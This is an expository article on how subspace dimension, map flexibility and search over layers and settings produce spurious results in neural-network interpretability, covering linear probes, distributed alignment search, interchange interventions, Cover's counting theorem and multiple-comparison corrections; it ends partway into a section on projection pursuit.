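# How subspace dimension and search capacity create spurious structure in learned interpretability maps

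## What a learned interpretability map is and how it can be wrong

Interpretability research studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A network processes an input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. Researchers can record all of these numbers, but they mean little on their own. Many methods therefore fit a function that links them to something a person can name, such as whether a sentence contains a negation or whether two objects in the input are equal. This function is called a learned map.

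To learn a map, a researcher compares a very large number of candidate functions and keeps the one that scores best. That function may score well because it reflects the network, or because so many candidates were compared. Spurious structure is structure that a method reports but that the network does not have or does not use.

### Activations, subspaces and probes

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for one input, and its number of coordinates, d, is the representation width. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. At each layer of Alpaca, every token (a word or piece of a word) has an activation with 4,096 coordinates. Each coordinate corresponds to one neuron.

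A model may represent a concept in a single neuron, along a direction (a fixed weighted combination of many coordinates), or across several directions at once. Any k perpendicular directions span a subspace of dimension k, where k can range from 1 to d.

The simplest learned map is a linear probe. It multiplies each coordinate of an activation h by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and predicts one of two answers depending on whether the total is above or below zero. The researcher fits the weights on n examples with known answers. A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network.

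Linear maps are a reasonable starting point for interpreting transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but a network doesn't have to represent information linearly. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) points out that the parts of a transformer communicate largely through matrix multiplication, and proves that any feature read out through such a linear interface must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. Saurez, Lee and Har also trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output layer instead of the usual linear one. In some runs, the network reached about 95% accuracy while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%.

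### Information present and information used

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat presence and use as separate claims that need separate evidence.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, for example, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order and fitted a probe for depth, the number of brackets open at each point. On the harder versions of the task, the probe's predictions correlated with true depth at about 0.67. Removing the directions the probe found did not reduce the network's accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket back to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points,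 while blocking a random link cut it by about one. Further interventions suggested that the depth directions help compute that link. The removal result therefore shows only that the directions were unnecessary where the researchers removed them, not that the network does not use depth.

Other studies also find a gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a conversation partner's expertise is easiest to read at layer 8 of a language model, but changing it there has no effect, and it starts to influence the output only near layer 36. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander and colleagues (2020) built training tasks in which a linguistic property could not help the model, and their probes still recovered the property. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also finds the reverse in vision transformers that count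 objects. In the middle layers, the object tokens influence the count, although a probe can barely read the count from them.

To learn whether a network uses a property, a researcher has to change the activations and observe how the network's behavior changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed a property and measured how much worse the network performed. An interchange intervention is more specific. The researcher runs the network on a base input, replaces part of its activation with the same part of its activation on a source input, and lets the network finish. Replacing the entire activation is called whole-state patching and involves no learned map.

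### How distributed alignment search works

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part to replace. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. In one of the paper's test cases, used as the example here, a small network receives four objects w, x, y and z. It must answer True if the two objects within each pair, (w, x) and (y, z), are equal in both pairs or unequal in both.

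1. State a causal hypothesis. The researcher writes down a small program that the network might be running. Here the program stores whether w equals x, stores whether y equals z, and compares the two results. Other programs solve the task just as well, for instance one that stores only the first of these relations, so the hypothesis needs rivals.

2. Build pairs of inputs and work out what the hypothesis predicts. Take the base (A, B, C, C) and the source (D, D, E, F). The correct answer to each is False. Now put the source's value for the first relation, "equal", into the program while it runs on the base. Both relations are then "equal", and the program returns True. The prediction differs from the network's normal answer to either input, so copying the source's answer across would not satisfy it.

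3. Freeze the network and train a rotation. The researcher picks a layer and a subspace dimension k. A d × d orthogonal matrix turns the activation space without stretching it, so that each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout, and training adjusts only the matrix.

4. Swap k coordinates. The procedure rotates the base and source activations, copies k rotated coordinates from the source into the base, rotates the result back and lets the network finish. If b and s are the two activations and P is the projection onto the k chosen directions, the patched activation is b + P(s − b). Gradient descent compares the output with the prediction from step 2 and turns the rotation to bring them closer. When k equals d, the swap becomes whole-state patching and the rotation makes no difference.

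5. Score the result. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts.

An IIA figure needs a baseline because even a random rotation can score well above zero, so comparing a result with zero can make a hypothesis look much better than it is. In the Alpaca study, the model had to say whether a price fell between two bounds. With a random rotation, Wu and colleagues measured an IIA of about 0.50 for two of their hypotheses and about 0.60 for the other two. The learned rotation peaked at around 0.72 for the latter two, and they judged both hypotheses inaccurate.

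The IIA score also depends on which pairs are used to compute it. Geiger and colleagues reported IIA on the pairs they had trained on and took the best of three random seeds. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines IIA on new pairs, which is the safer convention.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) take an IIA of 100% to mean only that the hypothesis faithfully explains the network under the particular interventions performed. Another experiment by Geiger and colleagues shows why this qualification is needed. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they found a subspace that scored 100% when tested as a representation of the relation between two words (for example, that a taxi is a kind of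 car). A second rotation then split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The subspace held the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them.

### Why people search subspaces at all

Rotations add a great deal of freedom, and it is fair to ask why anyone wants them. Geiger and colleagues answer with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer True only when both are 1. Its two hidden neurons turn the input by 20 degrees:

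- H1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
- H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q
- output = H1 + H2 − 1.8, with True for anything above zero

The network answers correctly on all four inputs. The hypothesis is that it stores p in one place and q in another, then combines them. Suppose a researcher tests whether neuron H1 stores p by running the network on the base input (0, 1) and replacing its H1 value with the one from the source input (1, 1). If H1 stores p, the network should now behave as if both inputs were 1 and answer True. The source's H1 is 0.60 and the base's H2 is 0.94, so the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is False. The hypothesis therefore fails when each variable is matched to a single neuron.

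Rotating the hidden layer by −20 degrees before swapping undoes the network's own rotation, so the first rotated coordinate is exactly p and the second is exactly q. Swapping the first coordinate turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). Rotating back gives H1 = 0.60 and H2 = 1.28, and the output is 0.08, which is True. Every other swap works too, so IIA is 100%. The hidden layer already contained p, spread across both neurons.

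The example also shows that a wrong alignment can have a high IIA. This network has sixteen possible base-source pairs, and swapping H1 fails on only one of them, so the wrong alignment has an IIA of 94%. Even a network that always output False would score 75%, because the hypothesis predicts True for only four of the sixteen pairs.

### Four quantities to keep apart

With two neurons, the search has to find a single angle, while for Alpaca it has to find a rotation matrix with 16.8 million entries. People often call both "a linear subspace search", which leaves out most of what determines how easily the search can succeed by chance. Four quantities need separate names. The last column of the table gives their values in the equality experiment for the smallest network that Geiger and colleagues tested.

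| Quantity | What it counts | Equality experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Representation width, d | Coordinates in the activation | 16 |
| Subspace dimension, k | Directions the method may read or replace | 1, 2 or 8 |
| Number of examples, n | Examples or input pairs used for fitting | 640,000 |
| Map complexity | How flexible the fitted function is | One 16 × 16 rotation |

The activation width d, the subspace dimension k and the flexibility of the map can vary independently. A wider activation offers more directions to choose from, even when k stays at 1. A larger k moves more of the source into the base, whatever the width. A researcher can hold d and k fixed and still make the map far more flexible by replacing the rotation with an invertible neural network. Adding examples limits the freedom that all three provide, because the map must fit more examples at once. For linear probes, Cover's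 theorem gives the exact tradeoff between d and the number of examples n.

A large subspace does not guarantee high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the carry digit in written addition. The learned subspaces covered just over half of 4,096 dimensions, but IIA on new problems was only 1.6% for one model and 12.5% for the other.

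Search capacity is broader than any of the four because it covers every outcome the whole procedure could have fitted, across all the layers, token positions, subspace dimensions and random seeds the researcher tried. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), for instance, k is only 1 because the variables are binary, but the procedure trains a separate rotation for every candidate layer and token position and then keeps the best location. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS also leaves k to a manual search. The version that Wu and colleagues built for Alpaca learns k during training, which replaces the manual search with another fitted parameter.

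### Three kinds of false finding

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways interpretability results go wrong, which are estimation error, a class of explanations that fits poorly, several incompatible explanations that fit equally well, and a measurement that does not match the claim. The list applies to interpretability in general. For learned maps, the dangerous failures are those with high scores, and it helps to sort them by where the score came from.

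The score can come from an accidental fit, a pattern that appears in the sample only by chance. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. At each layer, they took the main directions of variation in the activations and correlated each with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual significance threshold, which about one comparison in twenty passes by chance when there is no real relationship. They deliberately omitted the standard correction for multiple comparisons and do not expect the correlations to survive it. An accidental fit fails on new data because a fresh set of sentences has different chance patterns, and it becomes rarer as n grows.

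In the same exhibit, a simple probe on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences. More data would not remove this second result. Random weights scramble the words of a review but do not erase them, and the probe can learn which scrambled words go with praise. In such a case, the map computes the variable from rich activations, and the network only passes its input along.

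Map complexity matters most here. Suppose one coordinate holds one bit and another holds a second bit. A nonlinear probe can report whether the two are equal even if no part of the network has compared them. A flexible enough probe can recover any property that is computable from the input, a limit that *Excess Separability* (2026) takes from earlier work on probing. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, therefore warns that probe accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model.

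Maps tested by intervention can also be wrong. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rotation in DAS with an invertible neural network and applied it to untrained language models. In the task, one person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. The models could not do the task, yet IIA reached 100% on a held-out test set. It collapsed only when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A map that has learned the task itself can therefore pass a held-out test made of new examples of the same kind, while a test with systematically different examples may reveal the problem. Adding more training examples of the same kind can even help such a map, because it has more to learn from.

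A map can also combine real directions into a pathway that the network does not use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden neurons take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The network therefore copies x through the third neuron. The first neuron varies with x but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always zero.

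Swapping along the direction that mixes the first two neurons equally, from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had replaced the stored number. In fact, the swap has carried variation from the disconnected neuron into the dormant one. This works for every pair of numbers, so IIA is also 100% on new data, and a larger n would not help. Nor would a simpler map, since this one is already linear with k = 1. The problem is detectable because no input to this network produces the state (3, 2, 1). Grant and colleagues found that common intervention methods, including DAS, often push activations outside their natural range, which is sometimes harmless but sometimes activates hidden pathways that appear to confirm the hypothesis.

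Researchers disagree about whether an unused route counts as a false finding. In their 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about distributed representations. The toy network gives this view some support, because rotating its hidden layer can make the suspect direction the one that carries the signal. Which direction is "real" is therefore partly a choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that in an actual transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, which makes the label much less arbitrary there. The dispute matters a good deal to anyone claiming to have found where the network keeps a variable during normal operation, but less to a researcher who only wants to steer the output, since the swap does change it.

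## Count what a linear map of given dimension fits by chance

Suppose a researcher replaces the labels in a probing dataset with coin flips and retrains the probe. The activations no longer predict the labels, so any fit is accidental. For a linear probe, an exact formula gives the probability of a perfect fit. It depends only on the number of examples n and the subspace dimension k, which equals the representation width d if the probe uses the whole activation. The researcher must have fixed the subspace without looking at the labels, because the formula doesn't account for the freedom added by searching for a good one.

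### Cover's counting theorem

There are 2^n ways to give each of n examples one of two labels. A linear probe separates a labelling if some flat boundary has all the examples with one label on one side and all the rest on the other. In 1965, Thomas Cover proved that a boundary through the origin can separate exactly this many of the labellings:

C(n, k) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose k−1)]

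The formula does not depend on where the points lie, as long as they are in general position, which means that every set of k or fewer points is linearly independent. In a plane, for example, no two points may lie on the same line through the origin. Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical learning theory of structured data*, call this a rather weak condition, because points drawn independently from a distribution that covers the whole space satisfy it with probability 1.

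The proof adds the points one at a time, as Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, explain. Take any separable labelling of the first n points and add a new point. Sometimes a boundary that produces this labelling can pass exactly through the new point. Tilting it slightly one way or the other then gives the new point either label, so the old labelling turns into two. If no such boundary exists, the old labelling forces the new point's label and turns into only one. The total therefore grows by the number of labellings that split in two. A boundary that has to pass through a given point has one dimension less to move in, so that number is C(n, k−1), and

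C(n+1, k) = C(n, k) + C(n, k−1).

The recursion starts from C(1, k) = 2, since a single point can take either label, and C(n, 0) = 0. It gives 6 of the 8 labellings for three points in a plane, and 6 + 2 = 8 of the 16 for four points.

Dividing C(n, k) by 2^n gives the probability that a boundary can separate random labels, which equals the probability of getting at most k−1 heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. When n ≤ k, this probability is 1, so the probe can fit every labelling. When n = 2k, the number of tosses, 2k−1, is odd, so heads and tails cannot tie. Getting at most k−1 heads then means getting fewer heads than tails, which by symmetry has probability exactly one half.

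For 100 randomly labelled points, the formula gives:

| Subspace dimension k | Chance of perfect separation |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.00013 |
| 40 | 0.022 |
| 50 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 0.978 |
| 64 | 0.998 |

Going from 32 to 64 dimensions makes a perfect fit go from nearly impossible to nearly certain. The change is more abrupt in high dimensions, and the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes it as approaching a step at n = 2k. With the 4,096 coordinates of an Alpaca activation, a probe can perfectly fit 8,000 coin flips about 98% of the time, but 8,400 only about 1% of the time.

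*An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) shows that the constant in a linear probe, which lets the boundary move away from the origin, counts as one extra dimension. For 100 points in 32 dimensions, the constant doubles the chance of perfectly fitting random labels to about 0.00028, but in 4,096 dimensions it hardly matters.

### How much variance a probe explains by chance

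Many probes predict a number, such as bracket depth, instead of a yes or no. Researchers usually score them by R², the share of the target's variance that the fitted map accounts for. If the target is pure noise, a probe with k directions and a constant, fitted to n training examples, has an expected R² of k/(n−1) on those examples.

The n target values form a vector, and subtracting their mean leaves n−1 dimensions in which it can vary. The readings along the k directions span k of these dimensions, and least squares projects the target onto them. A random vector has, on average, an equal share of its squared length in every dimension, so the projection keeps an average of k/(n−1) of the squared length. With 256 directions and 1,000 examples, that is 256/999, or 0.26.

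*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the full distribution of R² for noise targets, a Beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (n−k−1)/2. With 256 directions and 1,000 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.02, and about 95% of noise targets have an R² between 0.22 and 0.29. A training R² of 0.25 would therefore be no evidence of a real relationship. An R² of 0.30 would be unlikely by chance, but the standard correction, 1 − (1 − R²)(n−1)/(n−k−1), reduces it to 0.06.

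In interpretability, the target is usually not random. For example, the input determines how many brackets are open. The calculation still applies, because *Connecting model-based and model-free approaches to linear least squares regression* (2018) proves the same law for a fixed target when white noise replaces the measurements used to predict it. The null result can therefore describe how well k directions of noise predict this particular target, without any assumptions about how the target arose.

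The R² calculation also accounts for partial fits, which Cover's theorem does not cover. If a researcher fits a least-squares probe with 256 directions to 1,000 coin flips and classifies by the sign of its prediction, it gets about 72% of the training labels right. Cover's formula puts the chance of perfect separation here at practically zero, so a researcher who checked only that formula might mistake the 72% for a finding.

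### What happens on new data

A probe of any dimension is right half the time on new examples labeled by fresh coin flips. The table shows how the training scores of a 256-direction probe fall toward chance as n grows. All the targets are noise, and the held-out R² is the expected value for Gaussian activations.

| Examples n | Training R² | Held-out R² | Training accuracy on coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
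| 512 | 0.50 | −1.0 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | −0.35 | 72% |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | −0.026 | 56% |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | −0.003 | 52% |

Held-out R² is negative because the weights the probe fitted to noise add error to its predictions on new data, making them worse than guessing the mean. Scoring on held-out data therefore removes most of the problem of accidental fit, but some remains when the test set is small. With 100 test examples, a probe that has learned nothing still reaches 60% accuracy or more about 3% of the time, which matters once a researcher has tried a few dozen probes.

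A general result in statistical learning theory relates the gap between training and held-out error to the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that can be arranged so that a class of functions can produce every possible labelling of them. For a boundary through the origin, the VC dimension is k, while Cover's capacity, the number of points at which his probability reaches one half, is 2k. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, stress that the two figures measure different things. The VC dimension requires every labelling to be possible for the most favourable arrangement of points, while Cover's capacity requires half the labellings to be possible for almost all arrangements.

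With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no larger than

2 × √( 2 × [k × log(2en/k) + log(2/δ)] / n ).

This bound holds for every linear separator at once and for any distribution of independent examples, and that generality makes it loose. For 32 dimensions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it allows a gap of 44 percentage points, whereas a least-squares probe trained on random coin-flip labels would have a gap of about two points. Pastore and colleagues consider such bounds often too loose for practical use. The formula is still a fair guide to scaling, because the gap depends mainly on the ratio of k to n. Doubling the subspace dimension therefore requires about twice as many examples to keep the same bound.

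### Does the count hold for real activations?

Real activations don't look like random points. Their coordinates are correlated, the examples form clusters, and a few directions contain most of the variance. This structure does not by itself mean that a probe on activations with 4,096 coordinates has far fewer opportunities to fit labels by chance than the formula suggests.

Correlation alone does not have this effect. Candès and Sur (2018) point out in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* that multiplying the data by an invertible matrix never creates or destroys a separating boundary. If one direction has a thousandth of the variance of another, a probe with no limit on its weights can compensate by giving the weaker direction a weight about 32 times as large.

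Experiments on real images give the same result. In *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022) gave random labels to images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects, passed the images through fixed transformations, and fitted linear classifiers with almost no penalty on large weights. The training loss was indistinguishable from their prediction for independent Gaussian noise. For a squared loss, this prediction is equivalent to an R² of k/n.

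37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, an essay on pattern recognition, objects that Cover's theory treats all labellings as equally probable, which "does not hold in practice at all". This is a serious problem for predicting how well a classifier will do on a real task. A null distribution, however, describes labels that have nothing to do with the concept, and coin flips are a reasonable model of those. But labels can be arbitrary without being independent from one example to the next, and then the objection applies here too.

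### When the count overstates the danger

The count is too high when the activations' rank, the number of independent directions they span, is less than k. This happens when some coordinates are always zero or are exact linear combinations of others. Häberle and Bölcskei prove that C(n, rank) is an upper limit for any set of points. Exact repeats lower the true number further, because two identical activations can't take different labels.

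A penalty on large weights also lowers the effective dimension, and here the distribution of variance matters. Ridge regression, the most common such method, adds a penalty λ to least squares. Its effective dimension is the sum over all directions of v/(v + λ), where v is the variance along the direction. Suppose 10 of 256 directions have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1. With λ = 10, each strong direction counts as 0.91 and each weak one as 0.09, so the effective dimension is about 31. With λ = 0, it is 256. *ExplainIt!* (2019) simulated noise targets with 1,000 examples and about 500 predictors, where ordinary least squares has an expected R² of 0.5. Ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty brought R² close to zero.

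Papers on neural networks report other quantities under similar names, which are easy to put into Cover's formula by mistake. One is the participation ratio, (Σv)² / Σv², which describes how evenly the variance is spread. It is about 15 for the 256 directions above, but a probe without a penalty can still use all 256.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the data lie. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) estimated it at 21 to 34 for a language model's activations on three types of reasoning problem. A probe can still have many more dimensions to work with, because a surface can bend through many more directions than it has dimensions. For example, the points (t, t², t³, …, t^k), for different nonzero values of t, all lie on a curve of intrinsic dimension 1, but they are in general position in k dimensions,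 so the full count applies.

How much a linear map can fit by chance depends on how many linear dimensions the data span. Häberle and Bölcskei prove that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions spanned by any non-negligible part of the data. Using the smallest number keeps this figure low. If activations form ten groups, each filling its own 20 dimensions for a total of 200, the theorem gives a capacity of 40, because a sample could happen to come from only one group. Yet with 30 examples from each group, a probe can separate random labels on all 300 about 73% of the time. The rank formula, with k = 200, puts the chance near 100%. For clustered data, the capacity theorem can therefore greatly understate how often a probe fits random labels, so the rank is the safer number to use.

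### When the count understates the danger

Cover's formula averages over all labellings, and almost all of them have roughly equal numbers of each label. Many concepts apply to fewer than half of the examples. Candès and Sur calculated that when 90% of the labels are the same and none depends on the data, perfect separation is likely up to about n = 3.9k, rather than n = 2k. In their simulations with 4,000 examples, separation never occurred when k/n was below 0.24 and always occurred when it was above 0.28. With 4,096 coordinates, a probe could fit around 16,000 such labels perfectly, almost twice as many as Cover's formula suggests.

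They also found that the threshold moves in the same direction when the labels do depend on the activations. A fairly weak relationship can therefore produce perfect separation on the training data and look much stronger than it is.

Counting related examples as separate causes a larger error. The activations of one word in a hundred different sentences cluster together, and they all get the same label if the label is a property of the word. Rotondo and colleagues worked out the simplest case, pairs of points that share a random label. A linear boundary can fit one pair per dimension if the two points are unrelated, about 1.55 pairs if their cosine similarity is 0.9, and two pairs if they are identical. The more alike the points are, the less the second one constrains the probe, but it still adds one to n.

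Manifold capacity theory extends this from pairs to clouds of any size. It asks how many clouds per dimension a linear boundary can separate when each cloud gets a random label. In Kuoch, Chou and colleagues, in *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds*, this capacity lies between 0 and 2 and is approximately

(1 + 1/R²) / D,

where R measures the size of a cloud relative to its distance from the origin and D measures the number of directions in which it extends. Large clouds are harder to separate than points because the boundary has to miss every part of them. With R = 1 and D = 20, the capacity is only 0.1, so 4,096 dimensions hold about 400 clouds, compared with about 8,200 points.

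Someone who treats each word as one example and applies Cover's formula overestimates the risk of a chance fit by a factor of twenty. People more often count tokens, which can underestimate the risk. For example, 350 words with 100 occurrences each give 35,000 tokens. In 4,096 dimensions, Cover's formula predicts that a perfect fit to random labels on that many tokens is practically impossible. But if the labels are assigned at random to words instead of tokens, there are only 350 clouds of tokens to separate, and a probe will probably separate them all.

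Testing on held-out tokens doesn't reveal the problem in this case. New occurrences of the same words fall into the same clouds, so the probe labels them correctly even when the division of the vocabulary is meaningless. The researcher has to hold out whole words, or whole sentences or templates if the labels follow those. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which linear probes reached high accuracy on tasks with random answers, in part because the representations had so many dimensions.

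The size of the effect also varies by layer. Kuoch and colleagues measured the clouds of activations that 64 types of object form in image-recognition networks. In later layers the clouds had a smaller radius and dimension, and capacity was higher, especially in networks trained with labels. Higher capacity makes every grouping of the objects easier to separate, including arbitrary ones. If a probe's accuracy rises with depth, part of the rise may therefore have nothing to do with the concept, so each layer needs its own baseline.

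Finally, a score can be far above chance and still not support the claim. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, a probe distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% cross-validated accuracy at layer 32 of a language model. A permutation test, which repeats the analysis with shuffled labels, put the probability of such a result by chance below 0.0002. Further tests showed that task format explained the separation entirely. Counting accidental fits could not have exposed the mistake, because the labels were related to the activations.

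## Count what the search over subspaces, layers and settings adds

Cover's theorem gives the chance of a perfect fit in a subspace that the researcher fixed without looking at the labels. Most researchers learn the subspace from the data, and many also pick the layer, token position and dimension k that score best. Each choice gives the method more ways to succeed by chance.

### A small learned subspace does not limit a binary probe

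Suppose a researcher finds a single direction in a 768-wide activation that separates two classes. Using one dimension is restrictive if the direction was fixed in advance. On 1,000 examples, a boundary through the origin could then produce only two labellings, one that follows the signs of the examples' projections onto that direction and its reverse.

Learning the direction removes this restriction. Let the columns of a d × k matrix U be the k learned directions. The readings of an activation h are Uᵀh, and a linear readout with weights w computes wᵀ(Uᵀh), which equals (Uw)ᵀh. A suitable U can make Uw any vector with d coordinates, even when k is 1. A learned subspace followed by a linear readout can therefore compute the same functions as a linear probe on the full activation, and its capacity depends on d rather than k. By Cover's formula, a perfect fit to 1,000 coin flips is practically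 certain when d is 768, even though the researcher can truthfully report a one-dimensional subspace.

The same holds for probes that predict a number. With 10,000 examples and a target of pure noise, a direction fixed in advance has an expected training R² of 0.0001. A learned direction has an expected training R² of 768/9,999, or 0.077, the same as a probe that uses all 768 coordinates.

The dimension k matters when several outputs share one subspace. A linear classifier with ten classes compares ten scores, and only the nine independent differences between them affect its answer, so a subspace with k = 9 or more doesn't limit it. With k = 2, the classifier has to divide a plane into ten regions, which leaves far fewer ways to fit random labels. In regression, ten separate linear predictions from 768 coordinates have 7,680 weights, but only 2 × (768 + 10 − 2) = 1,552 free parameters if all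 ten must use the same two learned directions.

In interchange interventions, the subspace dimension k matters regardless of the number of classes, because later layers respond to everything the swap changes. Even for a binary variable, swapping 64 directions is a different experiment from swapping one.

### How many subspaces a search can choose from

DAS trains a d × d rotation. When d is 768, the rotation has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 free parameters, but most of them have no effect on a swap. Rotating the k chosen directions among themselves doesn't change the subspace, and neither does rotating the other d − k among themselves. Only the choice of subspace matters, and it has k(d − k) free parameters, because each of the k directions can tilt towards each of the d − k directions outside the subspace.

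| Subspace dimension k (d = 768) | Free parameters, k(d − k) | Average share of a fixed vector in a random subspace, k/d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 767 | 0.1% |
| 64 | 45,056 | 8.3% |
| 256 | 131,072 | 33% |
| 384 | 147,456 | 50% |
| 768 | 0 | 100% |

The count peaks when k is half the width and then falls. At k = 768, which is whole-state patching, there is only one subspace to choose. High scores don't get harder to reach past the peak, though, because a larger swap also carries more of the source into the base.

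The last column shows what a subspace captures without any search. A vector's squared length is the sum of its squared components along d perpendicular directions. A random k-dimensional subspace is no more likely to align with one direction than another, so it contains k/d of the total on average. With k = 256, the average is a third, and the share varies little between random subspaces (its standard deviation is 2.4 percentage points). If a learned 256-dimensional subspace contains a third of the squared length of a direction already known to be important, it captures no more than a random subspace would on average. The same baseline applies when a researcher compares the subspaces from two training runs, because two unrelated 256-dimensional subspaces also overlap by a third on average.

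A continuous parameter has infinitely many settings, so turning the parameter count k(d − k) into a probability requires counting only the settings that differ enough to matter. This can be done with a covering number, the smallest number of subspaces such that every possible subspace lies within a distance ε of one of them. It grows roughly as (c/ε)^(k(d − k)), where c is a constant. If ten settings per parameter are fine enough, there are 10^767 candidates when k = 1 and 10^45,056 when k = 64.

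The union bound links the number of candidates to the risk of a false finding. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. If each of N candidates, fixed in advance, has a probability of at most p of reaching some score by chance, then the best of them reaches it with a probability of at most N × p. For a score that averages n independent right-or-wrong outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of exceeding the expected score by t at no more than exp(−2nt²). With probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate then exceeds its expected score by more than

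t = √( [log N + log(1/δ)] / 2n ).

For 100,000 independent pairs and δ = 0.05, this bound allows 9 percentage points of accidental fit when k = 1. When k = 64, it allows 72 points, which makes it useless. Reducing that to 9 points would take about 5.9 million pairs.

The formula describes the worst case because it counts every candidate separately, although many subspaces give nearly the same score. The binary probe is an extreme example, because 64 learned directions can fit no more labellings than one, even though the count is 59 times larger. The argument also requires neighbouring subspaces to have similar scores. This holds for a smooth loss but not always for accuracy, since a tiny rotation can flip an answer close to the boundary. The count is most useful for comparing designs, because the number of examples that guarantees a given margin grows in proportion to k(d − k).

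Random guessing could not exploit this freedom, because the chance that a random direction in 768 dimensions has at least half its squared length along a given direction is below 1 in 10^116. Gradient descent can reach such a direction by following the slope of the loss, so the number of rotations that training tries is a poor measure of search capacity. For the same reason, the random rotation that Wu and colleagues used as a baseline for Alpaca measures how well an unsearched subspace can do, but gives little indication of how far training could raise the score by accident.

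### Picking the best of many settings

Suppose a researcher tries 12 layers, four token positions, five values of k and three random seeds, for a total of 720 settings. The task has two equally common answers, and no map predicts them better than chance. On n test examples, the accuracies scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. If the accuracies are independent, the best of the 720 lies about 3.1 standard deviations above the average. A researcher who reports only the best setting would then report an accuracy of about 0.55 with 1,000 test examples and 0.66 with 100.

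Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give an approximation for the expected maximum of M independent, normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

μ + σ × [ √(2 ln M) − (ln ln M + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln M)) ].

For 720 settings this comes to 3.0 standard deviations, slightly below the exact figure. The leading term grows very slowly with M. Shrinking the test set therefore raises the best accuracy far more here than adding settings does. Trying 7,200 settings instead of 720 would raise the best accuracy on 1,000 examples only from 0.55 to 0.56, whereas keeping 720 settings and cutting the test set to 100 examples would raise it to 0.66.

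About 36 of the 720 worthless maps would pass an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction applies the union bound and requires each result to pass at 0.05/720. The best map would then need an accuracy of about 0.56 on 1,000 examples, or 0.70 on 100. This threshold is stricter than necessary when different settings give similar results, as neighbouring layers usually do. Repeating the whole search on shuffled labels gives a more exact threshold because it preserves these similarities.

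On the training examples, learning the subspace can inflate the score far more than choosing the settings. In the union bound, learning one direction in 768 dimensions adds about 1,770 to log N, while choosing among 720 settings adds 6.6. On new examples, each map is already fixed, so its flexibility no longer inflates its score, but picking the highest of 720 test scores still does. The usual remedy is to choose the setting on one held-out set and score only that setting on another.

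### Noise shows almost any pattern in some projection

Some searches use no labels. A researcher might look for a direction along which activations form clusters and only afterwards ask what the clusters mean. Statisticians call this projection pursuit, and it rates each direction by how far the distribution of activations along it is from Gaussian.

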